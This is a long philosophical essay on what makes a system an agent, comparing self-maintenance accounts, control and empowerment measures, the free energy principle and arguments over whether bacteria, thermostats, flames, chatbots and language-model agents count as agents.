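One way to find the source is to ask where the energy comes from. Kauffman, as well as Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno, stressed that a cell captures energy and channels it into work, as when it pumps charged atoms out through its membrane against the direction they would drift. This distinguishes pumping from the bursting of a cell that takes in too much water. But an energy test fails for the gliding bird, because it would attribute most of the flight to the wind. A statistical test might look for changes in the system that regularly come before changes in the surroundings.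 The usual measures assume that the pattern of influence is roughly linear and stays the same over time, which is often false of living things. They would also need many nearly identical dives and falls to detect when the diver leaves the cliff.

Barandiaran and colleagues settle for something weaker than causation, which they call modulation. They write it as three equations:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

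dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the system and E is the state of its environment. The first two equations are symmetrical because the changes in S and E each depend on both. Q stands for all the conditions under which the two interact, and p for those that the system can alter. In the third equation, the system's state changes p during some interval T. For the bird, p could be the angle of its wings. By tilting them a few degrees, it makes the same wind carry it somewhere else. For the diver, p is his contact with the ground. The cliff edge is also part of Q, but he cannot alter it, and on a gym floor the same movement would only make him hop forward.

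This handles the bird and the diver well, but as Barandiaran and colleagues admit, the modeler often chooses what counts as a condition and what counts as part of the state. If the modeler includes the wing angle in S, the first two equations cover everything and the asymmetry disappears. The asymmetry requirement is also easy to meet, since a thermostat that closes a switch changes how the boiler and the room interact. If a thermostat is not an agent, it must fail one of the other requirements.

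### Normativity

The Parkinson's tremor satisfies the first two conditions but isn't an action, so the definition needs a third condition, normativity. The system must regulate its interaction with its environment according to a norm of its own. If the norm comes from the purposes of a designer or observer, the success or failure is theirs rather than the system's. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system that only optimises a function fixed from outside should not be treated as a model of agency.

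Proponents of this view find the norm in the system's viability conditions. If a network of processes will run down unless certain things happen, then those things ought to happen for the network, whether or not anyone thinks so. On this view, an agent is a system that organises itself in this way and adjusts how it interacts with its environment to help keep itself going.

All three conditions must hold together. Surgery may restore a patient's body to health by the body's own standard, but the patient is not the agent, because the surgeon is the one acting. Under the full definition, a system is an agent for a particular coupling, meaning one way of interacting with its surroundings, so a woman can be an agent when she lifts a cup but not when her hand shakes.

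### The bacterium, step by step

The circle is easiest to see in a protocell, a simple precursor of the living cell. Barandiaran describes one with three reactions, in which A, B and C are its working molecules, F is food, W is waste and M is a membrane molecule:

A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

Together, these reactions turn one A and one food molecule into two A's, one membrane molecule and one waste molecule. The loop renews itself and builds its own container. If B produces M too slowly, the membrane decays faster than new molecules can repair it. If the membrane lets food in too fast, the protocell may burst, and if it lets food in too slowly, the reactions run down. The protocell already comes close to acting when its membrane adjusts the flow to avoid both outcomes.

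A bacterium does this on a larger scale and adds movement:

1. Its metabolism uses sugar to rebuild the membrane, the enzymes and the flagella, all of which decay.
2. Proteins in the membrane register whether the concentration of sugar outside is rising or falling.
3. If it is rising, the flagella reverse less often.
4. The cell therefore drifts towards more sugar, which feeds the metabolism that built the membrane proteins and the flagella.

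The bacterium is an individual because these processes depend on one another. The modulation is the change in how often its flagella reverse, and the norm is that its metabolism must have enough sugar to continue.

Real bacteria complicate the third step. Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food and ignores some that it can. Its main sensing circuit responds to certain molecules regardless of what they do for its metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues chose as their example a bacterium whose metabolism regulates its swimming, and they say that a subsystem would not count if it followed a fixed rule regardless of the state of the whole. A strict reading of this condition seems to exclude much of what *E. coli* does. But *E. coli* also has a sensor that responds to changes in its own energy supply, so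 some of its swimming meets the condition. Barandiaran and colleagues list reflexes, which help the organism but work independently of the rest of it, as an unsolved problem.

### Closure of constraints

A related group of philosophers and biologists has tried to define this circular organisation more precisely. In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio (2015) distinguish processes, in which matter and energy change, from constraints, which affect a process but stay the same while it runs. A sieve is a constraint on sifting flour because it determines which grains get through and isn't used up. An enzyme is a constraint on a chemical reaction because it speeds up the reaction without being consumed.

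A sieve and an enzyme both wear out over time. A cook has to buy a new sieve, because sifting flour does nothing to mend the old one. A cell makes new enzymes with the help of other constraints, such as the membrane that keeps the ingredients together, and these constraints depend on enzymes for their own repair. Closure of constraints means that each constraint in a network depends on others in the network and helps maintain them. Energy and matter still flow in and out. Not every cycle is a closure of constraints. The water cycle isn't one, because cloud, rain, river water and vapour are stages of a single process, and each turns into the next without maintaining it.

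Mossio and Moreno add that the constraints maintain themselves only collectively, and that this doesn't require the whole to exert an extra force on its parts. A heart, for example, constrains the flow of blood, which brings oxygen to the lungs, the vessels and the heart itself. Its beating also makes a noise, but only the pumping helps maintain the body that maintains the heart. Whether a heart is working properly therefore depends on how well it pumps, not on how loud it is or what a doctor prefers. A clock that runs slow is also failing, but only by its users' standard, because showing the right time does nothing to keep the clock in existence.

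Closure does seem to provide a standard that does not depend on an observer, in the sense that facts about the heart and the body determine which effects sustain them. A sceptic will reply that a rock also has conditions for staying in one piece, yet nobody says it ought to stay cool. The best answer is that the rock does nothing towards meeting those conditions, whereas the body's continued existence consists in its parts meeting theirs. This difference is enough to make sense of success and failure, but it does not answer the mechanistic critics who deny that anything matters to the bacterium as a result.

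### Habits that keep themselves going

If norms come only from metabolism, only living things can be agents. Barandiaran and colleagues did not want that restriction. They define agency in terms of processes and dependence, and the processes can be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity, loops of perception and movement, or social habits.

A habit can keep itself going much as a cell does. Someone who drinks coffee late in the evening sleeps badly, gets up late, falls behind with her work, and stays up the next evening with more coffee. Each part of the routine helps cause the next, and the routine fades if she stops performing it. It therefore has its own viability conditions, distinct from her body's. If self-maintenance is extended to habits in this way, an agent may act to preserve a way of behaving as well as a body. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation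 teleological?*, are more doubtful and consider closure outside biology highly unlikely.

Matthew Egbert and Barandiaran built a computer model of self-sustaining habits. The sensors and motors of a simple simulated robot connect to a medium that stores traces of what the robot has sensed and done. When the robot comes near an earlier state, the traces push its motors to repeat what they did before. Each trace weakens with time but grows stronger when the robot passes through a similar state again. A recurring loop of behaviour therefore renews the traces that produce it, and fades if it is interrupted.

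Egbert later tested the 2009 definition on this model. He argued that some structures in the simulation are autonomous individuals that can adapt to environmental changes in ways that help them persist. To work out what kind of adaptation this is, he compared it with the two kinds of bacterial swimming, one guided by metabolism and one independent of it.

The result supports the claim that the definition can, at least in principle, apply to something without a metabolism. But the individual Egbert found is a pattern in the robot's behaviour, not the robot itself. This suggests that a person's nail-biting habit could also be an agent, with an interest in continuing that she doesn't share. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that several kinds of self-maintaining system may overlap in one body, but they would need to say more about when the person acts and when only one of her habits does.

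### Flames, storms and flocks

Flames and hurricanes also sustain themselves, and Tomczyk asks what distinguishes them from the bacterium. Barandiaran answers with the example of Bénard cells, rolling columns that can form when a thin layer of liquid is heated from below. Warm liquid rises and cool liquid sinks, which carries heat upwards faster than still liquid would, and this flow of heat sustains the pattern. But all the molecules contribute to this single pattern in the same way, and the pattern has only one effect, whereas a living cell has different parts with different jobs. Also, neither a Bénard cell nor a tornado does anything to keep itself going when the heat stops or the weather changes.

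Barandiaran concedes that the line is not sharp, because some thunderstorms have distinguishable parts that support one another. Mossio and Bich likewise say it is controversial whether such self-organising physical systems determine themselves in a simpler way. Another reply, which Tomczyk takes from the biologist Howard Pattee, is that an agent selects between alternatives while a flame merely passes from one state to the next. As she notes, this seems to require a kind of causation beyond the laws that govern the system's dynamics, which is a lot to assume just to exclude flames.

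Adaptivity gives a simpler answer. A flame bent by a draught straightens afterwards, just as a ball rolls back to the bottom of a bowl, but neither registers a dangerous trend and responds to it. The same reasoning applies to a flock of birds, even though its members are living agents. Simulated birds will form a flock if each avoids collisions, matches its neighbours' speed and stays near the centre. Stapleton and Froese point out that such a flock can only exist or not exist. If the birds changed the rules to protect the flock, it would no longer be a flock of that kind.

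Adaptivity alone is not enough for agency, though. Someone could attach a sensor to a candle and have a machine add wax whenever it ran low. Unless the burning also kept the sensor and the machine in repair, this would only be a flame regulated by a separate device. The reply to the objection succeeds if self-maintenance and regulation belong to the same network, as they do in a cell.

### Salmon and bees

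Many Pacific salmon stop eating when they enter fresh water, swim upstream to breed, and die soon afterwards. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies of it. If an agent's norms are the conditions of its own survival, the salmon and the bee seem to fail by their own standard when they behave in ways typical of their species.

Defenders can look for a larger system that these acts maintain. Stapleton and Froese consider insect colonies, whose members depend on one another and act for the colony even when this harms them. The members keep the colony's food stores and temperature within safe limits, so the colony may meet the three conditions. For reproduction, Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) propose that the self-maintaining organisation extends across generations, so the parents' reproductive organs help to maintain a system that includes their offspring.

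Both replies explain what the behaviour is for, but they locate the norm outside the animal that acts. The bee's sting protects its colony, and the salmon's leap up the waterfall helps continue its lineage. The definition was supposed to locate the norm in the acting individual. It still covers a salmon that dodges a bear on the way upstream, because the dodge keeps the fish alive. The journey as a whole is harder to fit under the definition, although it is a much better example of an action than most of what bacteria do.

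### Aims unrelated to survival

A hunger striker acts against her body's needs, and someone doing a crossword acts without regard to them. Barandiaran and colleagues answer such cases by saying that biological survival is only one source of norms. A person may also act to preserve a habit or the coherence of her behaviour, and the threat may be only a tension that she tries to resolve. The hunger striker risks her body to remain the person her commitments have made her.

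This reply describes the hunger striker well, but a defender can suppose that any aim sustains some identity, and then no behaviour could count against the theory. The reply also fits one-off aims badly. A tourist who has never eaten an oyster, and never will again, may try one out of curiosity. She acts intentionally, but it is hard to find a self-sustaining pattern that would have been in danger if she had not tried it.

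A weaker version would require only that an agent be a self-maintaining system, and would allow it to acquire aims that do nothing to maintain it. This version can count the tourist and the salmon as agents. But it drops the claim that the conditions of survival determine every norm, so it needs another account of where the remaining aims come from.

### A standard too coarse for particular goals

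In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda argues that accounts based on self-maintenance show where agency fits into the physical world but do not adequately explain behaviour by its goals. He illustrates what it is to have a goal with a cheetah chasing a gazelle. If the gazelle had jumped a different way, the cheetah would have followed, because its movements vary with the circumstances in whatever way catching the gazelle requires.

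The cheetah will probably survive if this gazelle escapes, and it could live on a hare instead. But the chase will still have failed, and we can't tell that from what the cheetah needs to survive.

Defenders can reply that closure supplies finer norms than life and death. In the protocell, membrane molecules have to appear at roughly the right rate, and a shortfall counts as a failure long before the protocell dies. Low blood sugar is likewise bad for a cheetah that is in no danger of starving. This answers the objection that survival is only a yes-or-no standard, but it still doesn't single out the gazelle, rather than the hare, as the cheetah's target. To say that the cheetah was after the gazelle, we have to look at how its behaviour tracked the gazelle.

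Fulda's remedy is to combine two accounts. Following the philosopher Denis Walsh, he proposes that biologists first identify agents by how persistently and flexibly they reach their goals. They then use closure of constraints to explain how physical systems can behave that way. This combination seems right, because self-maintenance is most useful for explaining why a goal belongs to the organism and not to a designer, while control better explains which goal it is. This is the strongest objection to the claim that agency consists in self-maintenance alone, because it applies even to ordinary behaviour that helps an animal survive.

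### The five cases

On this view, the bacterium is the clearest agent of the five, at least when its metabolism influences its swimming. The thermostat regulates the room's temperature, but its makers gave it its boundary, the householder sets its norm, and keeping the room warm does not maintain the thermostat. The candle flame helps to sustain itself but regulates nothing, so it is at most a step towards agency.

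On this view, the chatbot is not an agent for much the same reason as the thermostat, since none of its answers helps to maintain the network that produced them. A language-model agent that runs for hours is more active, but it normally stops because it has finished the task, and people keep its hardware and software running until then. Under the extension to habits, its pattern of activity would be a candidate for agency, even though the trained network underneath was not, if the notes and routines it builds up came to depend on one another and decayed unless the agent kept renewing them.

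## The view that control of an environment is enough

Some writers think that steering part of the world towards a goal is enough for agency, whatever the system consists of. On this view, a robot that runs on mains power and fetches cups from a kitchen is an agent, because it takes another route if someone shuts a door and searches for the cup if it has moved. Neither Davidson nor the defenders of self-maintenance would call it an agent, since it cannot talk and nothing it does keeps it running. Supporters of the control view have to define steering so that it covers the robot and a hunting cheetah but leaves out a rock rolling downhill.

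### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback. A system with negative feedback detects the gap between the current situation and a goal, and acts to reduce it. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed that all purposeful behaviour needs this kind of feedback, because signals from the goal must direct the behaviour at some point. A torpedo that steers by the noise of a ship's engines receives such signals all the way to the ship. A machine aimed at a lamp may also hit it, but if the machine can't detect light, it can't use signals from the lamp to correct its path.

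Rosenblueth and colleagues also used feedback to explain a disorder of movement. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement, tries to lift a glass of water to his mouth, overshoots, corrects too far the other way and spills it. A machine with badly damped feedback swings about its target in much the same way. Each swing of the patient's hand is a correction towards his mouth, so the swinging is part of an attempt to do something, unlike a Parkinson's tremor.

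Requiring a purposeful system to receive signals from its goal is too strict. A man may search his pockets for matches he left at home, even though he can't receive signals from matches that aren't there. The obvious fix is to let a system compare its situation with a stored standard, as a thermostat compares the room's temperature with its set value. But then even very simple devices have purposes, including a toilet cistern, because it fills until a float shuts the valve.

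### Persistence and plasticity

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, follow the philosopher Ernest Nagel in naming two signs of goal-directedness that can be observed without looking inside a system. Persistence is the tendency to return to a path after being knocked off it, and plasticity is the tendency to find that path from many starting points. A dung beetle shows both when it hurries away from the pile with its ball of dung before other beetles can steal it. It keeps to its course over stones, through grass and across an experimenter's hand, and it gets away from the pile wherever it starts.

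Fulda defines the two terms slightly differently, with persistence as holding to a path despite disturbances and plasticity as changing the path to allow for them. On either definition, one successful journey proves little, because an observer has to know what the system would have done in other circumstances. Experiments can also reveal what a system uses to steer. When researchers fitted dung beetles with shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile, because they take their direction from polarised light overhead.

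Even a ball in a bowl has both marks of goal-directedness, since it rolls back to the bottom from any point on the side. Babcock and McShea accept this consequence and hold that a rock falling down a well is goal-directed to a minimal degree. They deny that the rock is therefore an agent, so they need a further condition for agency.

### Control from within

They require the guidance to come from inside the system. They compare two swimmers moving away from a beach, one carried out by a rip current and the other swimming out to escape some noisy children. Both trajectories are goal-directed in Babcock and McShea's broad sense, but the second swimmer's own wants direct her muscles. By control they mean that changes in one thing reliably lead to changes in another. If physics is deterministic, someone who throws a pair of dice determines how they land but doesn't control it, because differences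 in what she wants don't reliably change the numbers.

Babcock and McShea think agency comes in degrees, because a system can contain many layers of parts that direct other parts. A bacterium has a little, a beetle has more and a human being has a great deal. Their account doesn't require an agent to be alive, and they credit a hurricane with some agency once its rotating winds shape an eye inside it.

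Their most surprising claim is that a bacterium has less agency when it climbs a sugar gradient than when it tumbles about aimlessly in plain water, because the gradient partly directs it. They regard this as a virtue of the theory, on the grounds that organisms do best when they surrender some of their agency to their surroundings. But "control" can mean either freedom from outside direction or the power to bring about the result one wants. A walker with a map has less of the first kind than a walker without one, but more of the second. The second kind is the one that matters for pursuing goals, and sensitivity to the surroundings usually increases it.

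Tyler Burge's account of agency also depends on what happens inside the organism. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, quotes his description of primitive agency as "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism". The behaviour must come from the organism's central capacities and not purely from one of its subsystems. A patient's leg kicks by local reflex when a doctor taps the knee, whereas a footballer's kick draws on the coordination of her whole body. Burge extends the distinction to some single-celled organisms, which have no nervous system but coordinate their parts.

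Wong points out that primitive agency needs neither reasons nor a mind, which removes one common objection to the idea that machines can act. The cup-fetching robot has a central controller that coordinates its wheels and arm, so it seems to meet at least half of Burge's description. The word "functioning" is harder to apply, because an organism's functions are in some sense its own, while a robot's usually come from its builder. An engineer who borrows Burge's definition has to explain why that difference doesn't matter.

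### Learning from consequences

Machine-learning researchers call a program an "agent" if it learns by reinforcement, but not if it learns from labelled examples (supervised learning). Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that this usage marks a real difference. Both kinds of program learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs, and so meet a test drawn from the philosopher Fred Dretske, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output is good for.

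Suppose a program learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. Its answer to one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next, so it can do no better than get each answer right. Another program learns to move through a building. Going left earns 1 point and ends the run. Going right earns nothing at first but leads to a room where it can earn 10. After enough attempts, the program goes right because doing so lets it earn more later. On Butlin's account, this second program has goals because it exploits the effects of its outputs on its later inputs.

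Butlin (2023) distinguishes a more demanding form of agency. Some reinforcement learners only store a score for each move and repeat the moves with high scores. Others have a model of their environment and search ahead through it to predict the results of each possible move before making one. Butlin thinks that the simpler systems plausibly meet the conditions for minimal agency and that those that search ahead may reasonably be said to act for reasons. If the 10 points disappeared and the program learned of this, a searching program could turn left at once, much as the rats stopped pressing for food they had come to dislike. A program with only stored scores would keep going right until enough unrewarded turns had lowered the score for that move.

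*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) makes a stronger claim about the same ability, defining agency in both natural and artificial systems as the capacity to model what one's actions would cause. This definition explains why planners are such convincing agents, but it probably excludes the bacterium, which reacts to rising and falling chemical concentrations and, as far as anyone knows, doesn't compare possible futures.

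### Would it have acted differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it picks its actions, if those actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit fits this definition, because it would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, since it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider.

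They illustrate the test with a mouse that stands in the middle of three squares in a row and can step left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise it is on the left. If the mouse steps right, it gets the cheese either by going right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is there:

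0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Stepping left gives the mouse only a 0.30 chance of getting the cheese. The experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability 0.1, and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. Left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that is trying to get the cheese will switch. It should also switch if the experimenter leaves the cheese as it was but makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. If the experimenter makes both changes at once, stepping right is best again. A mouse that simply liked turning right would step right in every version.

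Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure for finding agents in a causal model, a diagram of which variables affect which. Their diagrams include ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, and "mechanism" variables, which describe how each ordinary variable depends on the others. If changing some other mechanism, such as the slipperiness of the ice, can change how a variable depends on the others, that variable may be an agent's decision. The procedure also identifies the goal. The mouse responds to the ice only because the mouse's position affects whether it eats, and it would stop responding if position made no difference to that. It would still respond to the location of the cheese even if eating the cheese had no further effect, so getting the cheese is its goal.

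A thermostat fails this test. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, and the room would get colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, but the thermostat alone is not. They say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts to a changed environment but the policy usually stays fixed once training ends.

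Butlin, by contrast, counts the trained systems themselves as agents. The disagreement partly depends on what can still change after training. A program with fixed internal numbers can still change its behaviour if it keeps a record of recent failures and uses it to choose the next move. If its left and right controls were swapped, such a program might detect the change and compensate within a few steps, passing the test without help from its makers.

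The test has a technical weakness. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that nobody has defined what makes a variable a mechanism, and that a modeller can describe the same situation with or without mechanism variables. In an example very like the mouse, the test finds an agent under one description and none under the other. The paper avoids this problem by defining its own measure for ordinary causal models. The objection does not affect the underlying idea that a system pursues a result if it would have acted differently had the result required a different action.

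### Influence in bits

Another proposal measures how much a system could affect its surroundings, leaving aside what it wants. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, introduced the measure in 2005. They treat a system's actions as messages that it sends through the world to its own sensors. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the largest amount of information that the later sensor reading could carry about the actions:

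Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)]

A is the next action or sequence of actions, and S is the sensor reading afterwards. The sum runs over every pair of an action a and a reading s. The term p(s|a) is the probability of a reading given the action, and p(s) is its overall probability. "Max over p(a)" means that we use the probability distribution over actions that makes I largest. The result is zero if the actions don't affect what the system senses.

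Empowerment is easy to calculate if each action has exactly one outcome. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that it is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of sensor readings the system can reach. They use a grid on which a simple agent can move north, south, east or west, or stay put. The agent senses only which square it is on, and it stays there if it walks into a wall.

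| Position | Squares within reach in one step | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 | log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits |
| Against one wall | 4 | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits |

In the corner, the agent still has five actions, but two of them have the same result as staying put. In two steps from an open square, it has 25 possible sequences of actions but can reach only 13 squares, which gives about 3.70 bits. From the corner it can reach six squares, which gives about 2.58 bits.

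Unreliable actions lower empowerment. On dry ground, the mouse's choice between left and right would be worth 1 bit. The choice is worth only about 0.19 bits if the mouse slips a quarter of the time, and 0 bits if it slips half the time. If it *always* slips the wrong way, the value returns to 1 bit, because the effect of each step is again certain. The mouse would then have to learn to step away from the cheese to get it, but the formula does not include whether the mouse can learn this. Empowerment measures the control that is available, whereas the *Discovering Agents* test checks whether a system adjusts its actions to use that control.

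Several later papers make a similar distinction. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a measure of what is possible for a body in its environment, rather than a score for any particular controller. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) notes that its version of the formula has no variable for a goal. An agent sitting idle in the middle of the grid therefore has the same 2.32 bits of empowerment as one passing through on its way to a goal, so empowerment alone cannot define agency.

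Empowerment can supply a goal if a system prefers states in which it has more empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that such a preference could help organisms survive. More sugar gives a bacterium more time to move around, higher rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. Salge and colleagues liken zero empowerment to death. They also acknowledge that an agent that seeks empowerment won't go to a place with few options merely because somebody wants it to.

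Control can also depend on survival, since a system usually has to last in order to control anything. In a simulation described in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), a system has to repair itself against noise. As noise grows and repair gets harder, the system eventually has no states left in which it can keep going, and its empowerment collapses at the same point. This is partly a result of the method, because the paper measures empowerment only over the states from which the system can remain viable.

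### The observer's choices

All these proposals require someone to decide where the system ends and what counts as an action or a goal. Klyubin and colleagues count only influence that the system can perceive, so the same body in the same room can get very different scores for control with different sensors. Under their definition, a patient who can make a certain neuron fire has no control over it if she never senses the result, even if a neurosurgeon can see it fire. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes the choice in its mathematics, as a term that specifies which parts of the future the agent seeks to control.

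Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is true of agency in general. They take over Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, counting adaptivity separately, and claim that each requires a choice the system itself does not settle:

- **Boundary.** A person who feels her way with a stick may count as one system with the stick or without it. A program's boundary may enclose its whole neural network or only the last few layers.
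- **Source of action.** Whether a causal model contains an agent depends on which variables the modeller included, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own method.
- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour at all.
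- **Adaptivity.** A fixed rule that sends different inputs to different outputs looks adaptive if any change of output counts, and unadaptive if only a change of rule does.

Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a system is an agent depends on the frame of reference, meaning a set of these choices. They argue for this philosophically and leave a formal proof to later work.

A relative property can still be real. A passenger walking along a train may move at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the track, and both figures are facts. Similarly, once we have fixed what counts as the thermostat and what its output is, it is a fact that the thermostat won't adapt when someone rewires the heater.

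The comparison with motion is limited, because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds from one frame to another, and nobody has such rules for agency. But Abel and colleagues go too far in calling the choices arbitrary. Saying that the rock has the goal of rolling downhill adds nothing to what we already know from gravity and the slope, whereas saying that the cheetah has the goal of catching the gazelle lets us predict which way the cheetah will turn. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest choosing frames by their power to predict or explain. That is close to Dennett's instrumentalism, and it would satisfy most people who think control is enough, but not those who want the boundary and the goal to belong to the system whether or not anyone finds them useful.

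### The free energy principle

One ambitious theory tries to derive the boundary and the goal from the mere fact that a system persists. According to the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, anything that lasts must spend most of its time in a limited range of states. A living fish is nearly always in water. For a fish, then, a reading that indicates dry air is improbable, or in the technical sense "surprising". A system cannot usually calculate surprise directly, but it can reduce an upper limit on it, called free energy:

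free energy = surprise + error of the system's guess about the causes of its sensations

The fish can improve its guess, which is perception, or it can act to get the sensations it expects, for instance by wriggling back into the pond. Surviving and controlling its surroundings are then the same process. The boundary between the fish and its surroundings is a "Markov blanket", a set of variables whose values, once known, leave us nothing more to learn about the states outside from the states inside.

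Kathryn Nave, in *A Drive to Survive* (2025), objects that the principle fits systems that keep returning to stable states, whereas an organism constantly rebuilds and changes the body that has those states. On her view, the theory leaves out the instability that makes living things need to act. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argued in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022) that a Markov blanket is primarily a feature of a statistical model, and that inferring a real boundary from it requires further assumptions. If they are right, the account still depends on the observer, who chooses the model. Critics also complain that the principle is too general, since many things that nobody regards as agents stay within a limited range of states. Friston's mathematics may describe what persistence and control have in common, but it doesn't show that they always occur together, and the mains-powered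 robot controls its surroundings without maintaining itself.

### Control with nothing at stake

Fulda thinks thermostats and guided missiles pursue goals but are not agents, because their designers fixed those goals from outside. But the origin of a goal can't be the whole difference, because parents and teachers give children many of their goals, and natural selection gave the cheetah its interest in gazelles.

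Changing a system's goal can reveal a difference that a measure of control can miss entirely. If a householder turns a thermostat's dial from 20 degrees to 5, the thermostat maintains the new temperature just as well as the old one. If a programmer swaps the signs in a chess program's reward, so that a loss earns +1, further training will teach it to lose without harming it. But a cheetah whose need for food was reversed in this way would be dead within a month. Having something at stake limits which goals a system can have and means that some failures harm the system itself.

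A system with nothing at stake may still act. A woman who gives up crosswords for sudoku loses nothing by changing her goal, but she was still acting when she filled in the crossword. Someone who thinks agency requires self-maintenance can reply that she is alive and has plenty at stake elsewhere. But her survival doesn't explain why she is trying to solve this particular clue, just as the cheetah's survival doesn't explain why it is chasing this particular gazelle. What she would have written for a different clue does help explain why she is trying to solve this one. Control therefore seems to be enough for pursuing a goal, though not for having an interest in whether one reaches it.

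### The five cases

The thermostat has a purpose in Rosenblueth and colleagues' sense, but it fails the *Discovering Agents* test unless we count its designers as part of the system. Someone who thinks control is enough can therefore deny that the thermostat is an agent. Unlike more sophisticated controllers, it can't detect that the effects of its actions have changed.

The candle flame only persists, as the ball in the bowl does. It has nothing like a policy that it could change if burning began to have other effects. Babcock and McShea attribute some agency to a hurricane, so they might have to attribute a little to the flame as well.

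The bacterium steers by feedback and coordinates its parts as Burge requires, so it is a simple agent on most of these accounts. It does less well on the *Discovering Agents* test. If the sugar began to carry a poison, a bacterium with a fixed sensing circuit would keep swimming towards it, and only natural selection over many generations would change the rule. In that respect it resembles the thermostat, except that designers rather than evolution would change the thermostat's rule.

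The chatbot comes closer to being an agent on this view than on the self-maintenance view. If a user explains that her phone shows only the first line of each message, the chatbot can put the answer first, so it adapts when the effects of its words change. But its control extends only as far as the conversation, and training that scores each answer separately gives it little reason to use one answer to bring about a later result.

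The language-model agent is the strongest candidate for agency among the artificial cases. It runs a command, reads the error message and tries something else. If it is told in its instructions that the usual "copy" command now deletes files, it can choose a different one. Its tools also give it far more ways to affect what it will read next. If control is enough, a system that reliably does these things is an agent while it works, even though it has nothing to lose if the task fails.

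## Whether language is enough: the dispute over language models

If control is enough for agency, some language-model agents already have agency. Anyone who thinks an agent must also want something, or have goals of its own, will require more than control. Wong distinguishes two ways to look for evidence of agency. A researcher can watch a system as a field biologist watches an unknown species, and ask whether its behaviour makes sense only as action. Or she can look inside it, as a physiologist would, for the organisation that acting requires. The case for agency in language models is much stronger by the first method than by the second.

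### Desires in a text file

The behavioural case draws on Dennett's instrumentalism. We take what he calls the intentional stance towards something when we assume that it has beliefs and desires, work out what it would be rational for it to do, and predict that it will do that. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if the intentional stance explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or a device would. A thermometer does not meet this standard, because it is more informative to say that liquids expand with heat than that the thermometer believes the room is warm.

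In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents, meaning language models with added memory and planning, meet this standard. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals, and then goes through the same cycle:

1. The program writes what happens near the resident into a file of memories, in ordinary English.
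2. The language model rates the memories for importance and picks out those that bear on the present situation.
3. The model draws general conclusions from them, for instance about what the resident values.
4. The model writes a plan for the day, which it can revise if something unexpected happens.

One resident's description included the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party. The resident invited everyone in town, asked what they would like to do at the party and worked their answers into the plan. Someone who didn't know the goal would see little connection between these conversations.

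Functionalists reach the same conclusion by looking at a system's internal states. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in a system, so a desire is a state that combines with beliefs to produce behaviour that would satisfy it. In Smallville, a sentence that begins "You desire that" plays this role. Jerry Fodor required beliefs and desires to have content that can be true or false, or satisfied or not, to cause behaviour, and to follow roughly the patterns of common-sense psychology. The sentences in a resident's file meet all three requirements. Fodor also held that people think in an inner language, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that for these agents the language is English.

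Some functionalists would still object, because they think beliefs and desires must work as they do in human brains. Others think that desiring something partly involves being disposed to feel pleasure at getting it. But most theories of desire require neither, and the residents satisfy surprisingly many of them.

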